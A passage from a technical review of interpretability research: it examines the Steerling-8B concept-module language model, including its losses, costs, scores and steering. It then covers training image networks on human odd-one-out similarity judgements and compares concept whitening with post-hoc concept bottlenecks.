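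Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They named each list themselves and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They clearly recognised a concept in 55% of responses and found the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Name | Mean fit (1–5) |
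|---|---|
| Written by Mistral-Small for this concept | 3.98 |
| Written by another person for this list | 3.50 |
| Taken from a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Taken from a neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic | 1.62 |

The machine-written names are clearly more than fluent guesses. Their lead over human names was also larger for coherent word lists (about 0.5 points) than for incoherent ones (0.2 points), as expected if the names describe real patterns. But the comparison with human names was uneven, because Mistral-Small saw 50 to 100 tags from each cluster and the people saw only the word list. The 34 concepts are also only 0.1% of the library. The study compared names with word lists, so it did not test whether anything inside Steerling-8B follows these concepts.

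### How the concept module splits the output

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask token replaces some of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block fully masked. Its backbone of 32 layers computes a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers for each position. An ordinary language model would compute the score of each token *y* directly as *h*·*W*<sub>y</sub>, where *W*<sub>y</sub> is a stored vector for that token.

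The concept module sits between the backbone and this last step. It writes the hidden state as a sum of three parts,

*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

- The known part is *k̂* = *k*₁*K*₁ + *k*₂*K*₂ + …, with one term for each of the 33,732 labelled concepts. The activation *k*<sub>i</sub>, between 0 and 1, says how strongly concept *i* is present, and *K*<sub>i</sub> is a learned direction.
- The unknown part *û* has the same form but uses 101,196 concepts without labels, which the model learns for itself.
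- The residual *ε* is whatever the other two parts leave over.

Since the last step is linear, every token's score splits in the same way:

*h*·*W*<sub>y</sub> = *k̂*·*W*<sub>y</sub> + *û*·*W*<sub>y</sub> + *ε*·*W*<sub>y</sub>.

Suppose the token "horse" has a score of 9. The direction for the labelled concept "equestrian sport" adds 5 points at full activation, and the concept is active at 0.8, so it adds 4 points. Other labelled concepts add 1 point, unlabelled concepts add 3, and the residual adds 1. Setting "equestrian sport" to zero and leaving the other terms unchanged removes exactly those 4 points, which lowers the score to 5.

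The sum is exact because the residual is defined as the difference between *h* and the other two parts, so it would be just as exact if the known concepts were random. Madsen and colleagues note that, with the residual included, the vector that reaches the last step is identical to *h*. The module therefore blocks no information, unlike the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues. The example also works only if the residual stays fixed. If the module recomputed the residual after "equestrian sport" was set to zero, the residual would make up the missing 4 points and the score would return to 9. How much the split explains thus depends on how training divides the information in *h* among the three parts.

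### Four losses and a schedule for the true labels

Pretraining adds up four losses with equal weights.

- The language loss is the error in predicting the masked tokens.
- The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label belongs to a chunk and an activation to a single token, so training first computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − (1 − *k*<sub>c,1</sub>)(1 − *k*<sub>c,2</sub>)…, over the chunk's masked tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.93.
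- The reconstruction loss trains *û* to equal *h* minus the known part that the true labels would produce.
- The independence loss penalises correlations between *k̂* and *û*. It removes only linear relations, so, as with concept whitening, a nonlinear copy of a concept can remain.

The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unlabelled concepts. Random dropout of the residual during training further discourages the model from relying on it.

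The labels apply to whole chunks rather than to the specific words that express a concept, and the loss only requires a concept to be active on one token in the chunk. The loss also treats every unassigned concept as absent, although the labelling model learned only from examples of concepts that were present. If the labelling model missed a concept, the loss penalises Steerling-8B for detecting it.

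During training, the output layer randomly receives either the predicted known part or the one computed from the true labels, meaning those from Atlas. The probability of using the true labels starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 by the middle of the 1.2-trillion-token pretraining. It then falls to 0 during mid-training, which adds 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code. This schedule protects the model from the poor predictions of the first phase and reduces leakage, much as independent training does in smaller bottlenecks.

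In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, lowering the probability to 0 during pretraining did not harm the model's language ability. But a rating of how well the directions *K*<sub>i</sub> match their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5. In the final phase of Steerling-8B's training, which uses only predicted concepts, the language loss can again reward activations that carry extra information.

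### Five conditions and the six claims

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. These conditions overlap with the six claims but don't cover all of them.

| Condition | Requirement | Corresponding claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept variables take part in computing the output. | Part of use |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, how an intervention changes the output. | Use |
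| Validity | Training covers the kind of state that the intervention creates. | None, but tests of use depend on it |
| Interpretation | The name and description say accurately what the variable encodes. | Correctness and purity |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the developer reports the rest. | Coverage |

None of the five conditions directly requires decodability, though a variable that fits its description would normally be decodable. The conditions don't require confinement even indirectly, so a model could meet all five while its unlabelled part held a second copy of "equestrian sport". Switching off the labelled concept would then lower the score of "horse" by exactly the predicted amount, but the copy would still raise that score.

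The first three conditions can also hold when there is leakage, as in the report's example of a variable named "sports" that encodes both sports and gender.

The split's predictions are exact only for changes inside the module, and only for the scores at that step. If a change leads the model to choose another word, the backbone computes new hidden states for the text that follows, and the split doesn't predict these.

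The main reason for choosing a diffusion model is to measure validly how much each input word matters. This requires a neutral replacement for the word, and ordinary language models never learn to represent a missing word. Steerling-8B is trained with mask tokens throughout, so the mask can serve as the replacement. Its attribution method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from the mask token's vector to the actual word's vector and averages how sensitive the output is along the way. Training includes the two endpoints but not the vectors in between, such as one that is half mask and half "saddle", although Madsen and colleagues describe this as a path of states the model was trained on.

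### How much does the module cost?

The module accounts for about 4% of the parameters at the 8-billion-parameter scale. If the concept library stays the same size, the module's share shrinks as the backbone grows, from 89% in the smallest test model to less than 1% in the largest models in use today. But the team hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each labelled concept takes 4,096 parameters to detect and another 4,096 for its direction, so a million concepts would take 8.2 billion parameters, as many as Steerling-8B has in total.

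Labelling the corpus took around 2% as much compute as training Steerling-8B, not counting the tagging by Mistral-Small. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the labelling model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations for 1.5 trillion tokens. Training Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²².

To test whether the module makes a model worse at predicting text, the team trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. They varied model size and the amount of training, then fitted curves to the loss. In the table, the floor is the loss that the fit predicts for unlimited parameters and data, with its 90% interval. Values are comparable only between models of the same type, because loss is measured differently for the two types.

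| Family | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Estimated floor |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues summarise the result as a small, fixed offset in the scaling exponents, rather than a disadvantage that grows with scale. Taken literally, the results imply that the models with concepts improve faster and would eventually overtake the others, but the paper does not claim this. Madsen and colleagues point out that the smallest models carry a concept library larger than their backbone, which makes them start badly and exaggerates their improvement.

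The data support the weaker statement that no growing penalty was visible in the tested range. That range is narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" in the report's summary. The compute budgets listed for the four families span a factor of 17 without the module and 31 with it. Only Steerling-8B extends the range, at about 250 times the largest of those budgets, and it has no matching model without the module. The intervals for the floor are so wide that they give little information about the penalty in very large models.

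The team used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats means that the probability the model gives the correct token is about 10% lower than predicted, in the geometric mean. This is a good forecast for such a large increase in model size, and a simpler extrapolation was off by 0.47 nats. It shows that the loss is predictable, but because it compares Steerling-8B only with models from its own family, it doesn't show whether the module increases the loss.

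Benchmarks give a rougher idea of how much pretraining on concept labels reduces overall performance. The table compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size from other developers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The last column shows each model's average score on a different set of six benchmarks after it was trained to follow instructions.

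| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

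Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the other six models before instruction training, and about 12 points below the average of the five with results afterwards. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, which could explain much of the gap. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses are also unrelated to concepts. Its pretraining data contained little mathematics and code, and a schedule that masked more and more of the text lowered its MMLU score by about a quarter from its peak, though mid-training later restored it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap the module caused.

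One experiment isolated the effect of a stricter module on performance. With the 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, the team removed the residual, so that all information had to pass through the labelled and unlabelled concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge with four options per question, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. The loss on ordinary text was also clearly higher from the start of training. Steerling-8B thus loses little performance partly because it keeps a channel that no concept explains.

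### What do the interpretability scores measure?

The report tracks four scores, all of which improved with compute in the small models.

| Score | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (0 to 1, higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Match between direction and name (1 to 5, higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
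| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

**Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts instead of the residual:

(|*k̂*·*W*<sub>y</sub>| + |*û*·*W*<sub>y</sub>|) / (|*k̂*·*W*<sub>y</sub>| + |*û*·*W*<sub>y</sub>| + |*ε*·*W*<sub>y</sub>|).

The numerator includes the unlabelled concepts. In the "horse" example, labelled concepts contributed 5 points, unlabelled ones 3 and the residual 1, which gives 8/9, or 0.89. The result would be the same if the labelled concepts contributed nothing and the unlabelled ones 8. So when the figure is 0.876, the labelled concepts' share of the output could be anywhere between 0 and 0.876.

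The unlabelled part strongly affects the concept contribution score. The team had compressed the matrix that stores the unlabelled directions to save memory. Without compression, the score rose from about 0.80 to 0.90, while the labelled directions matched their names equally well. The score can also mislead because its formula uses absolute values. If the labelled concepts add 10 points, the unlabelled ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the score is 0.95, although the residual supplies half of the final 2 points.

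**Concept loss** is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. When the team evaluated the labelling model on 597,000 new chunks, it assigned 4.93 million labels, or about 8.3 per chunk. A predictor that ignores the text and gives every concept the same probability, *p* = 8.3/33,732, has an expected loss of

−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.0023.

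With ten labels per chunk, the loss would be 0.0027. The first of these values rounds to 0.002, the same as Steerling-8B's loss. A predictor that also used how common each concept is would have an even lower loss, still without reading the text. For comparison, a model that gave a probability of 0.5 to each correct label and to an equal number of incorrect ones would have a loss of about 0.0003.

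Steerling-8B may still detect its concepts, since the reported loss of 0.002 is rounded from a value between 0.0015 and 0.0025, and the loss fell with compute in the smaller models. But a loss of 0.002 isn't evidence that it detects them well. It would be much more informative to report what share of the predicted concepts are correct and what share of the labelled concepts the model finds.

**The match with the name** is assessed using each concept's direction *K*<sub>i</sub>. The team lists the tokens whose scores the direction raises most and has Mistral-Small rate how well they fit the concept's name. For example, "Wiley" and "ISBN" would be good matches for "academic publishers". The average rating of 3.77 is encouraging, since 3 means that the tokens partially represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. It would be more informative alongside the average for deliberately mismatched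 names, because in the human study the wrong name from a similar concept still received 2.72 for its fit with a word list.

The module uses one set of weights to detect a concept and another, the direction *K*<sub>i</sub>, to write its effect. The rating tests only the direction. A concept could have a perfect direction for horse-related words and still become active in texts about tax law, or leak other information through its activation. No score in the table tests for either problem.

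**Dependence between the known and unknown parts** has no natural upper limit, so Steerling-8B's score of 1.546 is hard to interpret by itself. The score rose to 2.863 after instruction training, which means the parts overlapped more. The forecasts were also inconsistent. A fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16, so 1.546 looked better than expected. A fit that treated parameters and data separately, and matched the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, which made the result considerably worse than expected.

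### Steering with trained directions

Steerling-8B already has a direction for each concept, whereas a researcher steering an ordinary language model first has to estimate one. To steer the model, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the hidden states at the masked positions, from a chosen layer onwards, and scales it so that its largest effect on any token's score is the same for all concepts. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that steering only the positions that are still masked makes the effect fade as the text fills in, which helps to preserve quality.

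For 72 random concepts, a judge rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
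| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering the pretrained model produced more of the concept than prompting did, but reduced output quality. Building a concept into the architecture also wasn't enough to make it controllable. Steering failed for many of the rarer concepts, and about a third never became active in the module, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to training, during which the model never encountered an injected concept.

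Mid-training included four short phases in which concepts were injected. One loss trained the module to activate the injected concept, and another trained the model to give high probability to the words with the highest lift for that concept. In a separate comparison, these phases raised the concept rating only slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised the quality rating more, from 0.989 to 1.139. Benchmark scores barely changed. Even after mid-training, steering worked only about as well as prompting the pretrained model.

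The combined score also overstates quality because it is calculated from ratings averaged across texts. If one text is full of the concept but unreadable (2 and 0) and another is fluent but off-topic (0 and 2), both averages are 1 and the combined score is 1, although neither text is good. The mid-trained model's score is 0.963 when it is calculated for each text and then averaged. These figures are not comparable with those from *AxBench*, which also rates relevance.

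As with other trained edits, successful steering is only weak evidence of how the model uses the concept without steering. Suppression has a similar limitation because the method pushes the hidden states away from the concept and also directly lowers the scores of the tokens that the concept's direction favours. Terms about publishing may therefore disappear from the text while the backbone still represents the subject.

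### The computation before the module

The module explains the last step of the calculation. If Steerling-8B completes "The winner of the 1973 Kentucky Derby was" with "Secretariat", the split might show that "horse racing" raised that name's score. It would not show how the 32 layers before the module retrieved the fact, or why they activated "horse racing". Madsen and colleagues say that their definition covers particular questions about an output and does not make every neuron or attention head understandable.

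The training-data feature has a similar limit. It retrieves chunks whose representations resemble the output, but the team does not claim that these chunks caused the output.

A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it appear interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions, but the post doesn't test this. The objection is too strong as stated, because a labelled concept's term is part of the sum that determines each score. But the backbone could make a decision and pass it on mainly through the unlabelled concepts and the residual, while the labelled concepts describe the topic and add little. None of the four scores rules this out.

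Guide Labs has released both the base model and the instruction-trained one, so other researchers could measure how much worse the predictions become when the whole known part is deleted, and compare that with deleting the unknown part. They could also test for leakage by rounding the activations to 0 or 1, as Skirzyński and colleagues did with their robot classifiers. However, some of any drop in accuracy could come from removing genuine uncertainty about a concept.

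### Other language models with built-in concepts

Earlier concept-trained language models were smaller and had far fewer concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular datasets. For a news dataset, the concepts were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. People can check every concept in such a short list, but the list doesn't carry over to code or medicine. Other researchers have put concept bottlenecks into models of protein sequences.

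Some designs avoid concept labels. Backpack language models give each word several "sense" vectors and build the output from these, but a person has to work out afterwards what each sense means. PRISM, from 2026, computes each prediction as a mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. A user can read the examples behind a prediction, but the prototypes have no names.

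Steerling-8B has both labelled concepts and concepts that it learns without labels. According to Madsen and colleagues, its vocabulary has more than a hundred thousand concepts, three quarters of which are unlabelled.

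## Can human similarity judgements replace concept labels?

Every training method described so far needs a list of named concepts, but training on human similarity judgements does not. People decide which pictures belong together, and training moves the network's activations for the pictures closer together or further apart to match.

### Picking the odd one out

A participant sees pictures of, for example, a horse, a cow and a saddle, and picks the one least like the other two. A participant who picks the saddle has judged the horse and the cow to be the most similar pair.

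Most of this research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures showing 1,854 kinds of object. Its odd-one-out dataset uses one picture of each kind and now contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, equal to less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

To get the network's answer, the researcher computes a similarity *S* for each of the three pairs, usually the dot product or the cosine of their activations. The most similar pair belongs together, and the remaining picture is the network's odd one out. For training, a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

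*p*(*i* and *j* belong together) = exp(*S*<sub>ij</sub>) / [exp(*S*<sub>ij</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>ik</sub>) + exp(*S*<sub>jk</sub>)].

| Pair that belongs together | Odd one out | Similarity *S* | exp(*S*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and cow | Saddle | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Horse and saddle | Cow | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Cow and saddle | Horse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the human answer. It is 0.41 if the participant picked the saddle and 1.41 if the participant picked the cow. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 5 to all three would not change it.

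Picking the cow as the odd one out is reasonable, because horses and saddles go together in riding. Since people disagree about such triplets, no model can match every answer. The best possible accuracy is about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing, according to an estimate from 1,000 triplets that were each answered by 25 people.

### Which networks agree with people

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a wide range of trained image networks on this task. Accuracy on the task had a correlation of only 0.10 with accuracy at sorting photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The number of parameters made no visible difference. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective matched human judgements about equally well, while ResNet50 networks trained with different objectives varied substantially in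 how well they matched them.

Networks trained on images with captions, or on a very large and varied set of labelled images, matched human similarity judgements better than those trained on ImageNet. The difference was clearest after a linear adjustment, in which the researchers left the network unchanged, fitted a matrix *W* using the softmax loss above, and replaced each activation *x* with *Wx*. They tested the adjustment on objects not used to fit *W*.

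The matrix also improved agreement on two datasets that it was not fitted to, in which participants had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers compared these arrangements with the networks using representational similarity analysis, which lists the similarity of every pair of pictures for the people and for the network, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists. This improvement suggests that the matrix captured something about how people compare objects in general, not just how they answer triplets.

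The networks represented food and animals well but royal and sports-related objects poorly, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. Even after the adjustment, the best networks reached only 60% to 61.5% agreement with human judgements. Those trained on 400 million captioned images did about as well as those trained on 6.6 billion, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap and suggested adding other kinds of supervision.

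### Keeping close neighbours together

Fitting *W* to the judgements alone can damage the representation. Suppose an activation has two entries, one that separates animals from tools and one that separates breeds of horse. The judgements include only one picture of a horse, so they never compare two breeds. A matrix that triples the first entry and sets the second to zero may match the judgements very well, but it gives every breed the same activation.

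Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, measured this damage in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They found each ImageNet test photograph's nearest neighbour before the transform. It was still the nearest afterwards for only 12.2% of the photographs. Their alternative, the gLocal transform, minimises

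(1 − α) L<sub>human</sub> + α L<sub>local</sub> + λ‖*W* − *cI*‖².

L<sub>human</sub> is the loss on the odd-one-out answers. L<sub>local</sub> turns each photograph's similarities to all the others into probabilities, with close neighbours dominating, and penalises changes in those probabilities. The last term keeps *W* near a multiple of the identity matrix *I*, which would only rescale the space. With this objective, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

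The table shows the results for one large version of CLIP. In few-shot learning, a classifier receives five examples per class. Anomaly detection means noticing pictures that don't belong to a given class, and random guessing would score 50.

| Measure | Original | Fitted to judgements alone | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, new objects | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Rank correlation with one set of arrangements | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
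| Few-shot accuracy | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The two transforms agree with people equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 points, so measuring agreement alone would have missed the damage. When the researchers replaced the human answers with deliberately different ones, the transform either changed nothing or made the network considerably worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the judgements. Networks trained only on ImageNet did not reliably benefit, perhaps because they lack the concepts people use for these comparisons.

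A linear transform cannot add information. A probe with direction *v* on the new activations computes *v*·(*Wx*), which equals (*W*ᵀ*v*)·*x*, so a probe on the old activations could compute the same score. The transform can still help when there are too few examples to find the right direction, or when a method relies on distances, as the anomaly detector does.

### Ten million judgements from a teacher model

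Changing the network itself requires more data than people can easily supply. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a study published in *Nature*, used a teacher model to extend the human answers:

1. They took SigLIP, a large network trained on images and text, and fitted a linear transform to the THINGS judgements. A statistical model of the answers supplied a probability for each choice, so the teacher could also learn where people are unsure. Its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
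2. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's activations.
3. They drew 10 million triplets, with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and computed the teacher's probabilities for each triplet.
4. They fine-tuned other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values.

The students included ordinary image classifiers, networks trained without labels (DINOv1 and DINOv2) and networks trained with captions. To test them, the researchers collected similarity judgements on triplets of pictures from 473 people, in a new dataset called Levels. Coarse triplets contain pictures from three different categories, fine triplets contain three pictures from the same category, and boundary triplets contain two pictures from one category and one from another.

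| Triplets | Before | After | One person against the others' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The networks' scores improved most on the coarse triplets, as the researchers had predicted. A network can score higher than a person without being a better judge of similarity. If 60% of people pick the saddle, a typical person matches the majority's answer 60% of the time, while a model that always picks the saddle matches it every time.

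Fine-tuning also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. Its correlation with how long people took to judge a coarse triplet rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In one classifier, pictures of lizards, which had been close to some plants and fruits with similar colours and textures, moved towards other animals.

The researchers then trained new linear classifiers on the activations. With one example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, the gain reached 9.5 percentage points.

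The 10 million synthetic answers contain no information about human judgements beyond what is in THINGS, which covers one image of each of 1,854 objects. Where the teacher mispredicts human judgements, every student is trained on the same error, and sampling more triplets would not correct it.

### Similarities do not identify a variable

A similarity loss depends only on how activations are placed relative to one another. If a matrix *Q* rotates the whole space, then

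(*Qx*<sub>i</sub>)·(*Qx*<sub>j</sub>) = *x*<sub>i</sub>·*x*<sub>j</sub>,

so all similarities, probabilities and losses stay the same. A network with one neuron for "horse" and a network that spreads "horse" over 700 neurons can therefore have exactly the same loss. Yet such a rotation matters a great deal for single units, as Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment showed.

This is the main difference from a concept bottleneck or concept whitening, where the developer knows which unit or axis should respond to "horse". After training on similarities, someone still has to use labelled photographs to search for "horse", as in any other trained network. Even the finding about food and royalty depended on labels. A statistical model had extracted 45 dimensions from the odd-one-out answers, and the researchers took the labels for these dimensions from an earlier study with human raters.

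The loss also doesn't involve the network's output, so it places no condition on how later layers use information about horses. It doesn't favour a variable that encodes only whether a horse is present, either. Suppose the horse and the cow stand on pasture and the saddle lies in a workshop. The loss is the same whether the network pairs the two animals because they are animals or because of the grass. With only one picture of each kind of object, the human data can't show whether participants would still pair a horse with a cow if the horse stood on a beach.

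In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) show that a network and people can make the same choice for different reasons. They computed 20 million odd-one-out choices from the image classifier VGG16 and extracted dimensions from them in the same way as from the human choices. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as being an animal. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance or mixed the two. One network dimension seemed to correspond to the human animal dimension, but it was low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh. In a sizable fraction of the cases where the network and people chose the same odd one out, their choices rested on very different dimensions.

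VGG16 had not been trained on similarity judgements, so networks fine-tuned on them may share more of the reasons behind human judgements. But a high agreement score cannot establish that they do because, as Mahner and colleagues note, a single alignment score measures how much two representations agree, not why they agree.

There is some evidence that human-like geometry accompanies features that people can understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six image networks. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new picture. They located features more accurately in networks that agreed better with the THINGS judgements (rank correlation 0.84, *p* = 0.036). For the coarse triplets of Levels, the correlation was 0.71 and not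 statistically significant. Agreement on fine distinctions did not predict how well people understood the features.

With only six networks, one or two unusual ones could have produced this pattern. The features also differed in how focused they were, which predicted the participants' success even better, at 0.91. Colin and colleagues consider training on odd-one-out judgements promising, but their study compares existing networks and does not test whether such training makes features easier to understand.

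### Similar in what respect?

A fixed set of activations gives two pictures a single similarity score, but people's judgements depend on context. People may group a horse with a saddle when discussing riding, but with a cow when discussing mammals. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the neglect of context among the limitations of their 2025 study.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem by judging the odd one out relative to a context image. It notes that Amos Tversky rejected distance-based theories of similarity in 1977 because human judgements vary with context and are not symmetric. A dot product, by contrast, is always symmetric. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still predict human judgements well if the weights on the dimensions change with context.

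*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) uses judgements of similarity in a named aspect, so the same three pictures can have a different odd one out for each aspect. In one example, the overall similarity of video frames depends mainly on the camera angle and the sunshine, but a text prompt can direct the measure to the position of a cup's handle. Judgements about a named aspect give much more specific evidence about a concept than general judgements do, but they also require the list of names that odd-one-out judgements were supposed to avoid.

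### Training and testing on the same kind of judgement

A network fine-tuned on odd-one-out answers should do well on an odd-one-out test, just as a bottleneck trained on concept labels should predict those labels. How much more we can infer from a good score depends on how the test differs from the training.

The weakest test of a transform would be new triplets of the same pictures. The 2022 and 2023 studies held out whole objects, which shows that a transform applies to objects it was not fitted to. Levels adds new participants, but it keeps the odd-one-out task and takes its pictures from ImageNet, which was also used for the synthetic triplets.

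Arrangements and numerical ratings also change the task. The *Nature* study reports that correlations with arrangements rose by a factor of up to 14.5. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the one that rose 14.5-fold must have started below 0.07, and the factor mostly reflects that very low starting point.

All of these tests use human similarity judgements as the correct answer, so they cannot detect a mistake that people share. Suppose most participants pair a dolphin with a shark and pick a dog as the odd one out. Training on these judgements then moves the model's representations of dolphins towards those of sharks, and every similarity test scores this as progress, although it would be an error by a biologist's labels for "mammal".

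The classification tasks provide more independent evidence, because their labels don't come from similarity judgements. The BREEDS tests, on which fine-tuning consistently helped, are less independent than some of the others, because they use broad categories from a human-designed hierarchy and training on the coarse judgements also emphasises broad categories. This overlap is a harder explanation to apply to the gains on ImageNet-A, because its labels are ordinary, specific classes.

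## What do direct comparisons of the two approaches show?

Comparisons of concepts built in during training with concepts extracted afterwards have the same problem as tests of similarity training. A higher score can come from a better representation or just from training that more closely resembled the test.

### Whitened axes and extracted vectors

In 2020, Chen and colleagues compared concept whitening, which assigns each concept an axis during training, with concept activation vectors, which are extracted from ordinary networks. They used cropped photographs of 80 kinds of object and chose 14 of these kinds, such as airplanes and people, as concepts. A crop's score for a concept was its value on the assigned axis in the whitened network, or its projection onto the concept activation vector in the ordinary one. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the probability that a random crop with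 the concept scores higher than a random crop without it, where 0.5 is chance.

The whitened axes often had the highest AUROC, though not for every concept and layer. In the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, they reached 0.993 for airplanes, 0.966 for people and 0.906 for beds. In the second layer, the figures were 0.818, 0.757 and 0.692.

However, the extracted vectors were at a disadvantage in this comparison. Chen and colleagues fitted them to separate object crops from random pictures in the main dataset, which shows whole scenes, but tested them on telling one kind of crop from another. A vector that responds to tight framing would do well in training and fail the test. The results also depend on how scores from different parts of the picture are combined. For beds, the whitened axis's result ranged from 0.853 to 0.924 depending on that choice alone.

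Whitening is linear, like the transforms fitted to similarity judgements, so it adds nothing that a linear probe could not recover from the original activations. A well-fitted probe could match the whitened axis at each position in the picture. The advantage of whitening is that the developer knows in advance which axis represents the concept.

The earlier similarity figures for different concepts (0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 in the whitened one) should also be interpreted with care, because they compare whole activations, not extracted vectors. Suppose airplanes have the activation (10, 1, 0) and beds (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.99, but a probe separates them easily, and subtracting the common part (10, 0, 0) leaves two perpendicular vectors. A difference of means also removes this common part. Applying the same whitening and rotation to a frozen network would be a better control,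 because it would show how much of the separation comes from training.

Whitening lowered accuracy slightly. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.5% with the whitening module in the sixteenth layer, and to 54.0% with it in the fourth. The whitened networks had an extra pass through the training data, which may have made the drop smaller.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on 9,058 images of skin lesions. The whitened axis was better for "patient younger than 20", and all methods did about equally well for "lesion at least 10 mm wide". The network's decisions barely depended on the age axis. The most important of the 512 axes had no label and seemed to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also use for diagnosis.

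Plain whitening scored lower in the 2026 comparison by Barton and colleagues, at 0.67 on the same scale. That test used bird attributes and the seventh layer, so the difference may come from the layer's depth as well as from the finer-grained concepts.

### Bottlenecks built after training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced post-hoc concept bottleneck models in 2022. The developer freezes a trained network, fits a vector for each concept, and scores each input along every vector. The developer then trains a new classifier to predict the answer from these scores alone. A hybrid version adds a second classifier that takes the activations directly as input, which creates a side channel.

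Pahde and colleagues recommend using classifier weights rather than the difference of means for this purpose. The new classifier can compensate for a tilted vector, but it needs scores that detect the concept well.

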